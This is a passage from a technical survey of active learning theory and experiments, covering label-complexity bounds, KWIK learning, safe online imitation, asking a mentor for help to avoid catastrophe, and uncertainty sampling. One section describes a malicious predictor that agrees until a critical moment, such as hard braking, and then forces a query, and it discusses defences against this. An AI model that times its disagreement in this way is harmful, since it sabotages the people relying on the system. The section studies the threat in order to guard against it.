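Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that when the best hypothesis has a nonzero error rate η, even the best active learner may need on the order of η²/ε² labels to reach an error rate within ε of η.

An example with two hypotheses shows where the squares come from. Suppose η is 1 percent and the hypotheses disagree on 2 percent of inputs, where the human's answers are split almost evenly between them. If their overall error rates differ by ε = 0.1 percentage points, the better hypothesis matches 52.5 percent of the answers in that region. Identifying it with 95 percent reliability takes about 1,100 labels from the region, and reducing ε by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many. A passive learner needs 50 times as many labels as an active one, because only one random input in 50 falls in the region.

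This suggests that, in general, active learning should need only about η times as many labels as passive learning. Until recently, the general proofs didn't establish this, because their bounds multiplied η²/ε² by θ or a similar quantity. Passive learning needs on the order of d·η/ε² labels when ε is small, so these bounds showed an improvement only if θ was below about 1/η.

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed that factor from the leading term, the part of the bound that dominates as ε becomes small. For every hypothesis class, the leading term is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to η. Ignoring constants, it is 10 times smaller if the best hypothesis is wrong 10 percent of the time and 100 times smaller if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) established the baseline for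 this comparison by settling, up to constant factors, how many random labels passive learning needs. For noise-free labels, *Activized Learning* (2012) had already proved that active learning eventually needs fewer labels than any given passive method, for every class with a finite VC dimension.

Hanneke's theorem is consistent with the lower bounds based on the star number. As η approaches zero, the leading term disappears, but in the interval class the remaining terms must still total at least on the order of 1/ε. Letting the learner invent inputs to query doesn't always remove this requirement. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for linear separators under Gaussian inputs, when labels can be wrong and the rarer label covers a fraction p of inputs, such a learner still needs on the order of 1/p or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller, just to deal with the rarer label. With perfect labels,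 it could find an example of the rarer label by querying points extremely far from the centre. But real inputs almost never fall there, so every label in that area could be wrong without noticeably raising η.

There are two possible ways to avoid the η²/ε² label requirement. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) lets the learner abstain on uncertain inputs for a controlled penalty, so it doesn't have to predict labels that are nearly coin tosses. This restores label counts that grow with powers of log(1/ε), without assuming low noise. It wouldn't help with question 700, where the predictor is confident and wrong. The requirement might also be avoidable if the human always gives the same answer to the same question, so that all errors come from the limits of the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) lists active learning in this setting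 as an open problem and suggests that its advantage over passive learning may be significant.

### Where disagreement is a poor guide

CAL and A² treat every input in the disagreement region alike, so they can request far more labels than necessary. Price and Zhou show this with a class of N numbered hypotheses. On the first N inputs, each hypothesis outputs 1 only on the input that matches its number. On another log2 N inputs, its outputs are the binary digits of that number. With N = 1,024, querying the ten inputs in the second group identifies the right hypothesis. But the hypotheses disagree on all 1,034 inputs, and a learner that picks among them at random takes about 100 queries to reach even one of those ten.

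Their own algorithm favours inputs that divide the weight evenly. It picks at random from a set of high-contention inputs, because an adversary could predict a rule that always chose the maximum-contention input and make exactly those labels wrong. If the best possible method needs m queries to get within a constant multiple of η, theirs needs at most about m·log |H|, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Improving on this logarithmic factor in general is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless many famously hard problems also have efficient solutions.

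The guarantee requires full knowledge of the input distribution, the freedom to query any input, and a computation over every hypothesis. It also doesn't make a hard class easy to learn, and for the 1,000 single-exception models, m is itself on the order of 1,000.

### Labels that an adversary corrupts

A² tolerates wrong labels if they come from a fixed source, but an adversary could corrupt only the earliest ones. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) showed that such corruption can make RobustCAL, a standard successor to A², fail. If the early labels make the best hypothesis look bad, the learner deletes it and stops querying the inputs that would have revealed the mistake. A passive learner in the same position recovers because uncorrupted labels eventually outnumber the corrupted ones.

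RobustCAL still works under corruption if it discards hypotheses a little more cautiously and no more than an eighth of the examples are corrupted at any of its checkpoints. For the general case, Chen and colleagues designed CALruption, an algorithm that never permanently discards a hypothesis. It estimates how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one and uses these estimates to set the probability of querying each input. If only poor hypotheses disagree with the best one on an input, CALruption queries that input with low but nonzero probability.

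If C is the total amount of corruption in a stream of n examples, CALruption needs on the order of C extra labels and comes within about ε + C/n of the best error rate. A thousand corrupted labels in a stream of a million examples therefore require about a thousand more labels and raise the error rate by up to roughly 0.1 percentage points. The bound on this added error stays below one in 100,000 only if the adversary corrupts fewer than about ten of the million labels.

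### Decision trees and a guarantee of zero errors

Until 2026, nobody had calculated the disagreement coefficient, θ, for decision trees, although they are among the most common classifiers. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) proved that for n data points and trees at most d tests deep, θ is at most on the order of (ln n)^d. The bound requires that no branch tests the same feature twice and that the data fill a regular grid.

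Both conditions matter. If a branch can test a feature twice, it can cut out a thin slice of the data, and θ grows at least as fast as n^(1/k), where k is the number of features. If the points lie along a diagonal instead of filling a grid, a tree can isolate any one of them and flip its label, as in the single-exception models, and θ grows in proportion to n.

The paper also introduces an algorithm with a different kind of guarantee. Its error on the given data is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best tree, whereas the methods above guarantee an error rate of at most η + ε. If some tree labels all the data correctly, the algorithm must therefore return one that makes no mistakes. This guarantee would be needed for Christiano's fixed list of 100,000 questions.

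The number of labels grows only as a power of ln n, but the power is large, since the bound includes a factor of (ln n)^(2d + 2). With n = 100,000 and trees two tests deep (d = 2), this factor alone is about 2.3 million, so the bound exceeds the number of labels needed for the whole list. The bound becomes useful only for much larger datasets, though the algorithm may need far fewer labels in practice.

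### What a day without a bad answer costs

Apart from the decision-tree result, these theorems limit the average error rate. In Christiano's problem, however, a single unacceptable answer makes the whole day a failure. If the system answers 100,000 randomly drawn questions a day with an error rate of ε, it makes 100,000·ε mistakes a day on average. At ε = 1/100,000 that is one mistake, and only 37 percent of days have none. For 99 percent of days to have no mistakes, ε must be about one in 10 million.

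If the same 100,000 questions come up every day, each accounts for 1/100,000 of the distribution. An error rate below that means the model makes no errors, and a model that gets even one question wrong will repeat that error every day.

The label cost depends heavily on the class and on the type of noise:

| Problem | Labels for ε = 1/100,000 | Time at one label a day | Labels for ε = 1/10,000,000 |
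|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, perfect labels, CAL | 23 | three weeks | 32 |
| Threshold, 1 percent random mistakes, each question asked five times | 115 | four months | 160 |
| One narrow interval, perfect labels, even chance of finding it | 50,000 | 137 years | 5 million |
| Two hypotheses, η = 1 percent, near coin tosses where they differ, active | 11 million | 30,000 years | 110 billion |
| The same two hypotheses, passive | 540 million | 1.5 million years | 5.4 trillion |

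In the second row, the human's mistakes are independent, so a majority of five answers is wrong in only about 1 in 100,000 cases. In the fourth row, the overall rate of wrong labels is the same, but they are concentrated where the two hypotheses differ. Repeating questions helps much less there because the answers are split almost evenly. This may matter less than the label count suggests, since both answers may be acceptable when humans are evenly divided on a question.

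The interval row is closer to Christiano's problem. The time in that row grows in proportion to the number of questions a day, so going from 100,000 questions to a million would raise it from 137 years to 1,370.

When no hypothesis in the learner's class matches the truth, more labels may not reduce the error rate enough. If the best hypothesis in the class has an error rate of 1 percent, a learner whose error rate is within one in 100,000 of that still gets about 1,000 questions wrong each day when it answers 100,000 a day.

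## Proved guarantees when an adversary picks the questions

The guarantees for CAL, A² and query by committee assume that later questions come from the same source as the training questions. A system's own behaviour can break this assumption. Taylor and colleagues suppose that the Soviets learn the tank classifier is in use and disguise their tanks to look American. They want guarantees that a system eventually makes no significant mistakes, and they cite a framework from 2008 as a precedent.

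*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework called KWIK, in which the learner can answer a question or reply "I don't know". An opponent picks the correct hypothesis from a class H that the learner knows, then picks the questions one at a time. When the learner replies "I don't know", it receives the correct label, so each such reply is a query. A run fails if any answer is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit however long the questions continue.

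Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three paths. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It first tries the middle path, which costs 13. If it then fits weights to the costs it has seen, a natural fit predicts a cost of 14 for both other paths, so the agent takes the middle path forever, even though the top path costs 12. A KWIK learner instead checks which costs can be deduced from its observations. It can deduce that the bottom path costs 14, but the observations don't determine the cost of a step on the top path, so the agent tries that path and finds that it costs less.

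### At most |H| − 1 queries

When the hypothesis class is finite and the labels are noiseless, the learner can choose its queries by the same rule as CAL. It answers a question if all the surviving hypotheses give the same answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know", receives the label, and discards the hypotheses that the label contradicts.

The proof is the same as for visible hypotheses. The correct hypothesis is never removed, so any answer the remaining hypotheses agree on is right, and each query removes at least one of the |H| − 1 others. The proof doesn't depend on where the questions come from, so the limit of |H| − 1 queries holds for any order.

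For the 1,000 single-exception models, the KWIK learner makes at most 999 queries, the same limit as for a learner that sees the models and picks its own questions. However, when the KWIK learner queries depends on when the questions arrive. If the exception questions arrive in numerical order on the first day, it queries questions 1 to 700 that day, and the human's yes to question 700 leaves only the correct model. The learner never gives a wrong answer, but a human who can label one question a day would need almost two years to supply those 700 labels, and the system would have to leave the disputed questions unanswered in the meantime.

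In other classes, a learner that can't control the order of the questions may need far more queries. Suppose a threshold lies at one of a million positions and the correct label is 1 from there upward. A learner that picks its own questions needs 20 queries. If an opponent asks about position 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and the threshold is at the last position, each label eliminates only one possibility and the learner needs 999,999 queries.

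Forbidding mistakes can also force a learner to make exponentially many queries. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several conditions, chosen from n possible ones, to hold at once. A learner that may guess can answer "false" when unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed how much allowing a single mistake can reduce the number of queries. Their learner queries only if at least √|H| surviving hypotheses support the minority answer, and otherwise gives the majority answer. Each query removes at least √|H| hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than √|H|. A refined version needs about √(2|H|) queries, or roughly 1,400 for the million thresholds.

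This saving requires the learner to be told about its mistakes. In the model of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner receives the correct answer even to questions it answered itself, whereas Christiano's system receives only the labels it requests. With the 1,000 single-exception models, only one model dissents on each exception question, so the learner would answer no to all of them. It would make no queries and get question 700 wrong every day.

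### Noisy answers and missing hypotheses

Noise raises the cost of certainty. To estimate the chance that a human says yes to one particular question, within 1 percentage point and with 95 percent confidence, Li and colleagues' method needs about 18,400 labels on that question:

(1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ) = 5,000 · ln 40 ≈ 18,400.

Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a version with 100 experts who give probabilities. The learner answers if all the experts with good records agree to within ε. Otherwise it queries the human and adjusts the experts' scores. The article notes that such proofs are hard to obtain for classes richer than a small finite set of experts or linear predictors.

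The guarantee also requires the correct hypothesis to be in the class. If model 700 were correct but missing from the class, the other 999 models would all answer no to question 700, and the learner would give the same wrong answer without querying the label. The limit on the number of queries would still hold, but the answers could be wrong.

Li and colleagues left open the case where the correct hypothesis is missing. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied a version in which even the best hypothesis may have some error. They found that learning can be substantially slower than in the original framework, even on simple problems. If labels are noiseless, the learner can fall back on a method that needs no hypotheses, which is to query each distinct question the first time it appears and remember the answer. This takes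 100,000 queries on Christiano's fixed list, so the number of queries again grows with the number of questions.

### Letting a bad predictor choose the question

A KWIK learner takes questions as they arrive, whereas the strategies that query maximum-contention points search for questions to ask. Searching is faster, but a malicious predictor can exploit it by disagreeing on a question that is harmful to ask. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* therefore adapts KWIK to Christiano's problem.

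In the scheme, the system answers each question before it sees the next. If the predictors with good records disagree significantly, the system asks the human, returns the human's answer, and scores each predictor on how well it predicted that answer. Otherwise, it returns the consensus answer. Ideally, the number of queries to the human would grow little faster than the number of predictors.

A bad predictor can still agree with the others until a particular question comes up, and then disagree. This gives it little control over what the system asks, because a question that arises in normal use is unlikely to be harmful to ask, but it gives some control over when the system asks. If the system drives a car, for example, a bad predictor might first disagree when the car needs to brake hard, making the system wait for a human who has no time to respond. With noiseless labels, the human's answer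 eliminates any predictor that was wrong, so each bad predictor can force only one such pause, but that pause can come at the worst moment.

As a partial remedy, the post suggests forecasting upcoming questions and settling disagreements about them in advance. This brings back some of the original danger, since the system is again searching for contentious questions. The search should therefore be weak, considering only a modest number of possibilities and not examining the predictors' internals. The questions it finds will then carry little information about those internals, so it will be hard for a predictor to steer the search toward a question designed to harm the human.

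### An imitator that asks with its leftover probability

The simplest KWIK procedure discards a hypothesis after one contradiction, which doesn't work when it is learning from a human demonstrator who acts partly at random. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner for that case. The learner tries to imitate the demonstrator in a world that never resets. It keeps a weight for every model of the demonstrator and updates the weights only on actions the demonstrator chose.

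At each step, the imitator ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and takes model n seriously if

w_n ≥ α · (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n),

where α is a small number set in advance. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the imitator takes the first three models seriously. The fourth holds only 1 percent of the total, which is below the 5 percent cutoff.

The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

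| | Turn left | Turn right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Imitator | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

As long as the true model is among the imitator's plausible models, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. It therefore never chooses an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. The imitator queries the demonstrator more often when the plausible models disagree more.

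Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. Each restaurant request has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the demonstrator picks each feature at random with a probability suited to the client. Each of these 12 probabilities can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

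In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit. Most steps involve no client, and all the models agree on those. Clients make about 12,300 requests per run, so the imitator handled roughly 96 percent of them without a query. But the true model was always one of the half million candidates, so the test does not show what happens when it isn't.

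### How the bounds depend on the true model's starting weight

Let w be the true model's initial weight, |A| the number of possible actions, and q_t the probability of a query at step t. Cohen and colleagues proved five results.

- The expected sum of q_t³ over all time is at most |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12). The query probability must therefore shrink toward zero, although the imitator may never stop asking entirely.
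- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among those the imitator takes seriously.
- If it does, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.
- If the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, the divergence between events under the imitator and events under the demonstrator grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3) after t steps. The average divergence per step therefore shrinks to zero.
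- Under the same condition, an event that would be sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true model stays in the set.

The second result requires α to be well below w. If α is w/100, the true model stays in the set with 99 percent probability, and the limit on the sum of q_t³ becomes roughly

24,000,000 · |A| / w⁴.

Halving w therefore multiplies the limit by 16. If the models are computer programs whose starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, the limit grows 16-fold for every bit in the true program.

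The limits are very loose in cases that are easy to check. For 1,000 equally weighted single-exception models and two actions, this limit is about 5 × 10^19, but the imitator would make at most 999 queries, because it always asks when the models' definite answers conflict and each reply eliminates at least one model.

The bound on the probability of unlikely events is just as loose. At the settings of the travel-agency test, with equal starting weights, it is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about 10^(−2.7 × 10^19), which is effectively never.

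Cohen and colleagues consider the fourth-power dependence on 1/w a weakness and do not know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator chooses every action. If at each step half the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, the true model's weight doubles each time, and twenty steps raise it about a millionfold. But they note that this fails when many models of similar weight each differ from the true one at a single, different step, as in the single-exception construction. Each label then raises the true model's weight only slightly.

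Christiano's objection to the imitator in Cohen's forum post concerned the same case, and it implies that a sharper proof could at best replace the fourth power with the first. With his estimate of w for a model of a human, even the first power is hopeless. In his reply, Cohen in effect argues for the initial period of demonstration, but he does not settle how much weight the models that rarely deviate will have afterwards.

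Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the class must contain the true model, a requirement they call infeasible in many realistic settings, and that choosing α requires an estimate of w, for which they can offer no general guidance.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) raise another objection to Bayesian methods: updating the weights of so many models is intractable in complex environments. They replace the prior with an assumption about similar situations.

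An agent receives T inputs and can query a mentor about any of them. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes this probability. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The goal is for both the regret and the share of inputs on which it queries the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

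The assumption, which they call local generalization, is that what the mentor does on one input is nearly as safe on a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action on x. Then for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of queries goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

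The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into sections, each with its own correct action, and uses more sections than the agent has queries. Suppose there are a million random inputs, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. The agent never queries at least 9,000 of the sections, and its guesses there are wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

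The construction works because the mentor's policy, meaning the rule that maps inputs to actions, can be arbitrarily complicated. The second theorem assumes that this policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best learner. The opponent may then choose every input freely.
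- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the opponent can choose only a probability distribution for each input, without concentrating it too heavily on any small region.

Thresholds on the real line satisfy the second condition but not the first. An opponent that can choose exact numbers can keep picking a point inside the remaining interval and force a mistake each time.

The algorithm keeps weights for a finite set of policies that approximates the class, queries the mentor at random with a small probability, and lowers the weight of any policy that gave the wrong action. This limits how often the agent is wrong. Before acting on a policy's choice, the algorithm also looks for the most similar earlier input on which the mentor took the same action. If none is close enough, it queries the mentor, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

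If n numbers describe each input, regret after T inputs shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of inputs queried like T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Both shrink slowly unless n is very small. For a million inputs, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and a query share of 10 percent when n = 1, but 0.52 and 72 percent when n = 10. At n = 10, the first expression doesn't fall to 0.01 until T reaches 10^42.

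In this model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, which it might do by never accomplishing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. In this setting, an action can permanently change which states the agent can reach, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. The paper gives the example of two unlabelled actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can only tell them apart by trying one.

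The proof links four learning problems in three steps.

1. It turns a learner that sees every correct answer into one that sees only the answers it requests.
2. It adds queries about unfamiliar situations, which makes the learner safe when mistakes can be catastrophic.
3. It shows that any algorithm with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor when actions have permanent effects.

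Under local generalization and standard assumptions about the policy class, the average reward lost per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about all of them. The new theorem covers infinitely many states, but its bound gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

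### How much of Christiano's question this answers

In *active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano distinguishes two ways errors cause serious trouble. A system may keep making errors that almost nobody corrects because they arise in situations that rarely or never occur, or a few errors may be enough for a catastrophe. He considers the first more fundamental and would leave the second until later.

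The theorems about asking for help mostly address the second problem. Their learners see each question before answering it and can stop in time. If the hypotheses are visible and one of them is right, KWIK does not need Christiano's assumption that the questions come from the same distribution every day. But it allows any number of queries a day, whereas Christiano allows only one.

For the first problem, the weakness of waiting for natural questions is that an error on a question nobody asks never leads to a query, and almost all the questions in the tree-structured version are of this kind. Some of these errors would still surface, because when the learner queries the human about the total number of 100-bit primes, the human asks the system about the two halves, which makes those natural questions too. The learner can then follow a disagreement between visible models down the tree, as in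 the recursive search, but it still misses errors that cancel out.

None of the theorems fully covers an opaque predictor. The KWIK procedure needs each hypothesis's answer, the imitator of Cohen and colleagues needs each model's probabilities and weight, and the algorithm from 2024 needs a list of policies. But the distance check in that algorithm compares inputs without using any hypotheses. The 2025 proof also lets a designer combine this check with any learning algorithm that meets certain conditions, so part of the system could in principle be a black box.

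That combination does not give Christiano the bound he wants. If the agent queries the human at random with probability p and there are K policies, the 2024 analysis limits the agent's mistakes beyond those of the best policy to 2·ln(K)/p². When the human labels one question in 100,000 and K is 1,000, the limit is about 140 billion mistakes. The bound therefore depends again on the number of questions per label, and now grows with its square.

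The method tolerates many mistakes because local generalization limits the harm from each one, but question 700, the only exception question whose right answer is yes, violates that assumption. If wrongly answering no is catastrophic, then either question 700 is far from all the others by the system's measure of similarity, or L is so large that the bound is useless. Plaut and colleagues proved that without local generalization, the guarantee can fail even when the policy class has a finite VC dimension and the opponent can't concentrate the inputs. If every departure from the mentor's action is catastrophic, the agent has to avoid mistakes entirely, and no algorithm can do that while the share of inputs on which it queries the mentor goes to zero.

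As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a strategy for opaque predictors that keeps the number of bad days from growing with N, or a proof that no such strategy exists. The tree-structured version of the problem also appears to be open.

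## Experiments comparing uncertainty sampling with random choice

Uncertainty sampling can run on an opaque predictor because it needs only the predictor's output probabilities. In the constructed example, noisy questions alone kept it from ever reaching question 700. Most experiments test it on models whose errors come from limited data, not from an adversary. Even in those experiments, its results range from much better than random choice to worse.

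### Larger savings when the final error is small

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, asked why uncertainty sampling helps much more on some data sets than on others. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature of an input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. On each of 21 public data sets, they ran uncertainty sampling and random choice, starting both with labels for 100 randomly chosen examples and continuing to 1,000 labels. Data efficiency is the number of labels random choice needs to reach a given error rate, divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs.

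Data efficiency was at least 3 on every data set where a classifier trained on all the data had an error rate below 10 percent, and it was lower on most of the harder ones. Its correlation with the inverse of that error rate was 0.79. The contrast was clearer on two artificial data sets, each made of two clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped so much that the best possible classifier would have an error rate of 21 percent, data efficiency stayed below 1.1. When they were far enough apart for an error rate of 1 percent, about 200 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave the same accuracy as 1,000 random ones.

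Random choice is less efficient because it uses most of its labels on inputs that the classifier already gets right with confidence. In logistic regression, the information a label carries about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers. This is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99, so one label on an input with p = 0.5 carries about as much information as 25 labels on inputs with p = 0.99.

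The average value of a random label depends on the final error rate E. If the classifier's probabilities match the actual frequencies, E is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. The larger of the two is always between 1/2 and 1, so the average of p(1 − p) is between E/2 and E. Dividing 1/4 by these limits gives

1/(4E) < data efficiency < 1/(2E).

Mussmann and Liang proved that a simplified version of uncertainty sampling needs 25 to 50 times fewer labels than random choice at an error rate of 1 percent, but at most two times fewer at 25 percent. Their proof assumes symmetric data and a very large number of labels. Hanneke's 2025 theorem, which covers every hypothesis class, has a similar dependence on the error rate.

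At an error rate of one in 100,000, the formula would predict at least a 25,000-fold saving. But it assumes that both methods eventually reach the same classifier, and they often don't.

### Stopping at a poor boundary

A classifier's zero-one loss is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Because minimizing this loss directly is too hard computationally, training programs usually minimize a smoother substitute, such as log loss. When the inputs to label are chosen at random, each new label moves the classifier, on average, toward a lower value of the substitute.

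Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, showed that uncertainty sampling changes which loss a training program minimizes, even when the program itself stays the same. Uncertainty sampling labels only inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. A small shift of the boundary changes the answers only on inputs near it, so they alone determine whether the shift raises or lowers the zero-one loss. On average, each update therefore moves the classifier toward a lower value of a slightly smoothed zero-one loss.

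This can be an advantage. Mussmann and Liang point out that in Lewis and Gale's original experiments, classifiers trained on 999 uncertain examples did better in six of ten categories than classifiers trained on all 319,463. The disadvantage is that the zero-one loss can have several local minima, and labels near the current boundary don't show whether there is a lower one elsewhere.

Suppose the correct label is 1 between 0.1 and 0.3 and again above 0.6, and the learner must use a single threshold. The best threshold, 0.6, gets 20 percent of inputs wrong. But a learner that starts at 0.15 finds labels of 1 on both sides and moves its threshold down. At 0.1 it finds zeros below and ones above, so it stays there, with an error rate of 30 percent. It never queries between 0.3 and 0.6, where all its predictions are wrong. The network that ignored the right-hand region in Cohn and colleagues'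 experiment failed in much the same way.

Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling on four clusters of points, where the zero-one loss had local minima at error rates of about 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Each run started with two labeled points, one from each class, and these determined which minimum it reached. Random choice ended at about 20 percent error, so uncertainty sampling could do better or much worse.

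They then made 2,860 runs on 22 real data sets, starting each run with between 2 and 7,000 randomly chosen labeled examples. Some runs ended with a lower error rate than training on all the data. But on most data sets, and for most sizes of the starting set, the average final error rate was higher than training on all the data gave. Larger starting sets reduced both the average error and the variation between runs.

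A larger initial random sample is therefore a sensible precaution, but it helps only in the regions it samples, and it will usually miss a very rare region.

### Too few labels for the number of features

The 21 data sets in the study of data efficiency all had fewer than 100 features, so 1,000 labels were at least ten times the number of weights to learn. By contrast, Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling*, trained logistic regression on 15 data sets with many features, using at most a quarter as many labels as features. They repeated each comparison with 100 different starting sets.

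On all 15 data sets, random choice was more likely to do better than uncertainty sampling over a substantial part of this range of budgets. On nine of them, the typical gain from uncertainty sampling was smaller than the typical loss. Uncertainty sampling usually did better once there were enough labels, but the number needed varied between data sets.

Neither label noise nor a poor early model fully explains this. Tifrea and colleagues proved that the problem can arise even when labels are noiseless. It also appeared when they gave the learner "oracle" uncertainty, measured by each input's distance from the true boundary instead of the model's current estimate of it.

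This happens because, with fewer labels than features, many boundaries fit all the labels, and training picks the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Inputs close to the true boundary differ little in the feature that matters, so training separates them mainly by accidental differences in the other features.

For example, suppose each input has one informative number, whose sign gives the correct label, and 200 numbers of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has two labelled inputs, one from each class, and fits the boundary through the origin that separates them by the widest gap. If their informative numbers are 3 and −3, the classifier mislabels about 18 percent of new inputs whose informative number is 3 or −3. If they are 0.1 and −0.1, the kind of inputs uncertainty sampling is meant to select, the noise almost completely determines the boundary,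 and the classifier mislabels about 49 percent of the same new inputs.

When Tifrea and colleagues removed the quarter or half of the inputs closest to the true boundary, uncertainty sampling improved considerably and beat random choice at many budgets. A larger random starting set also helped.

### Results in favour of uncertainty sampling

Small changes to the method can prevent it from getting stuck. Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, analysed a linear classifier that queries each example in a stream with probability

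1/(1 + μ|s|),

where s is the classifier's score for the example, which is zero on the boundary, and μ is a constant set in advance. With μ = 1, the learner always queries an example on the boundary, but queries one with a score of 9 only 10 percent of the time and one with a score of 99 only 1 percent of the time.

If some linear classifier separates the two classes with a clear gap, the error rate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples the learner has seen, labelled or not. A learner that labels every example has the same rate. Noisy data adds a term proportional to the amount of noise. The number of queries can be far below n if most examples lie far from the boundary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a particular saving. It also relies on the classes being separable, and they aren't in the four-cluster example or the two-interval threshold problem.

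The most encouraging theory for neural networks concerns rare features. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network on artificial images. Each image contains some noise and one feature that reveals its label. Usually the feature is strong and common, like the front view of a brown male lion, but sometimes it is weak and rare, like a lion with an unusual colour or pose.

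After training on a small starting set, the network recognises the common feature but has barely learned the rare one, so it is least certain about images with the rare feature. Uncertainty sampling selects those images, and Bu and colleagues proved that the retrained network then has a small test error. If the same number of images is chosen at random for labelling, the test error stays large. For example, if 100 images in a pool of 10,000 have the rare feature, a random batch of 100 contains one of them on average, while the 100 images the network is least certain about could all have it.

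They proved the same for a diversity rule, which selects the images that differ most from those already labelled. Both results require a pool with enough examples of the rare feature. For uncertainty sampling, the network must also have low confidence on images with a feature it hasn't learned, since the method would skip any rare images that the network misclassified with high confidence.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general data set, seems to make this kind of uncertainty more useful. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested classifiers on ambiguous tasks. For example, if all the training examples are red squares and blue circles, they don't show whether a blue square belongs with the squares or with the blue objects. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty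 sampling than with random choice, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models tended to select the examples that resolved the ambiguity, such as objects against unusual backgrounds, like the American tank on a sunny day in the tank parable.

### Choosing preference data for language models

Developers train language models partly on preferences. A person, or a model used in place of one, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model to make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In online DPO, the model being trained generates the pairs, so a selection rule has new pairs to choose from at every step.

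In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (April 2026) compared random selection of preference pairs with one active method. The method selects the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then takes from these the pairs with the largest reward gap, where the model, compared with its starting version, favours one response over the other most strongly. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using about 10,000 pairs in each setting. Six judge models, including three versions of GPT-5, took turns supplying the labels, and each judge also scored the results. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

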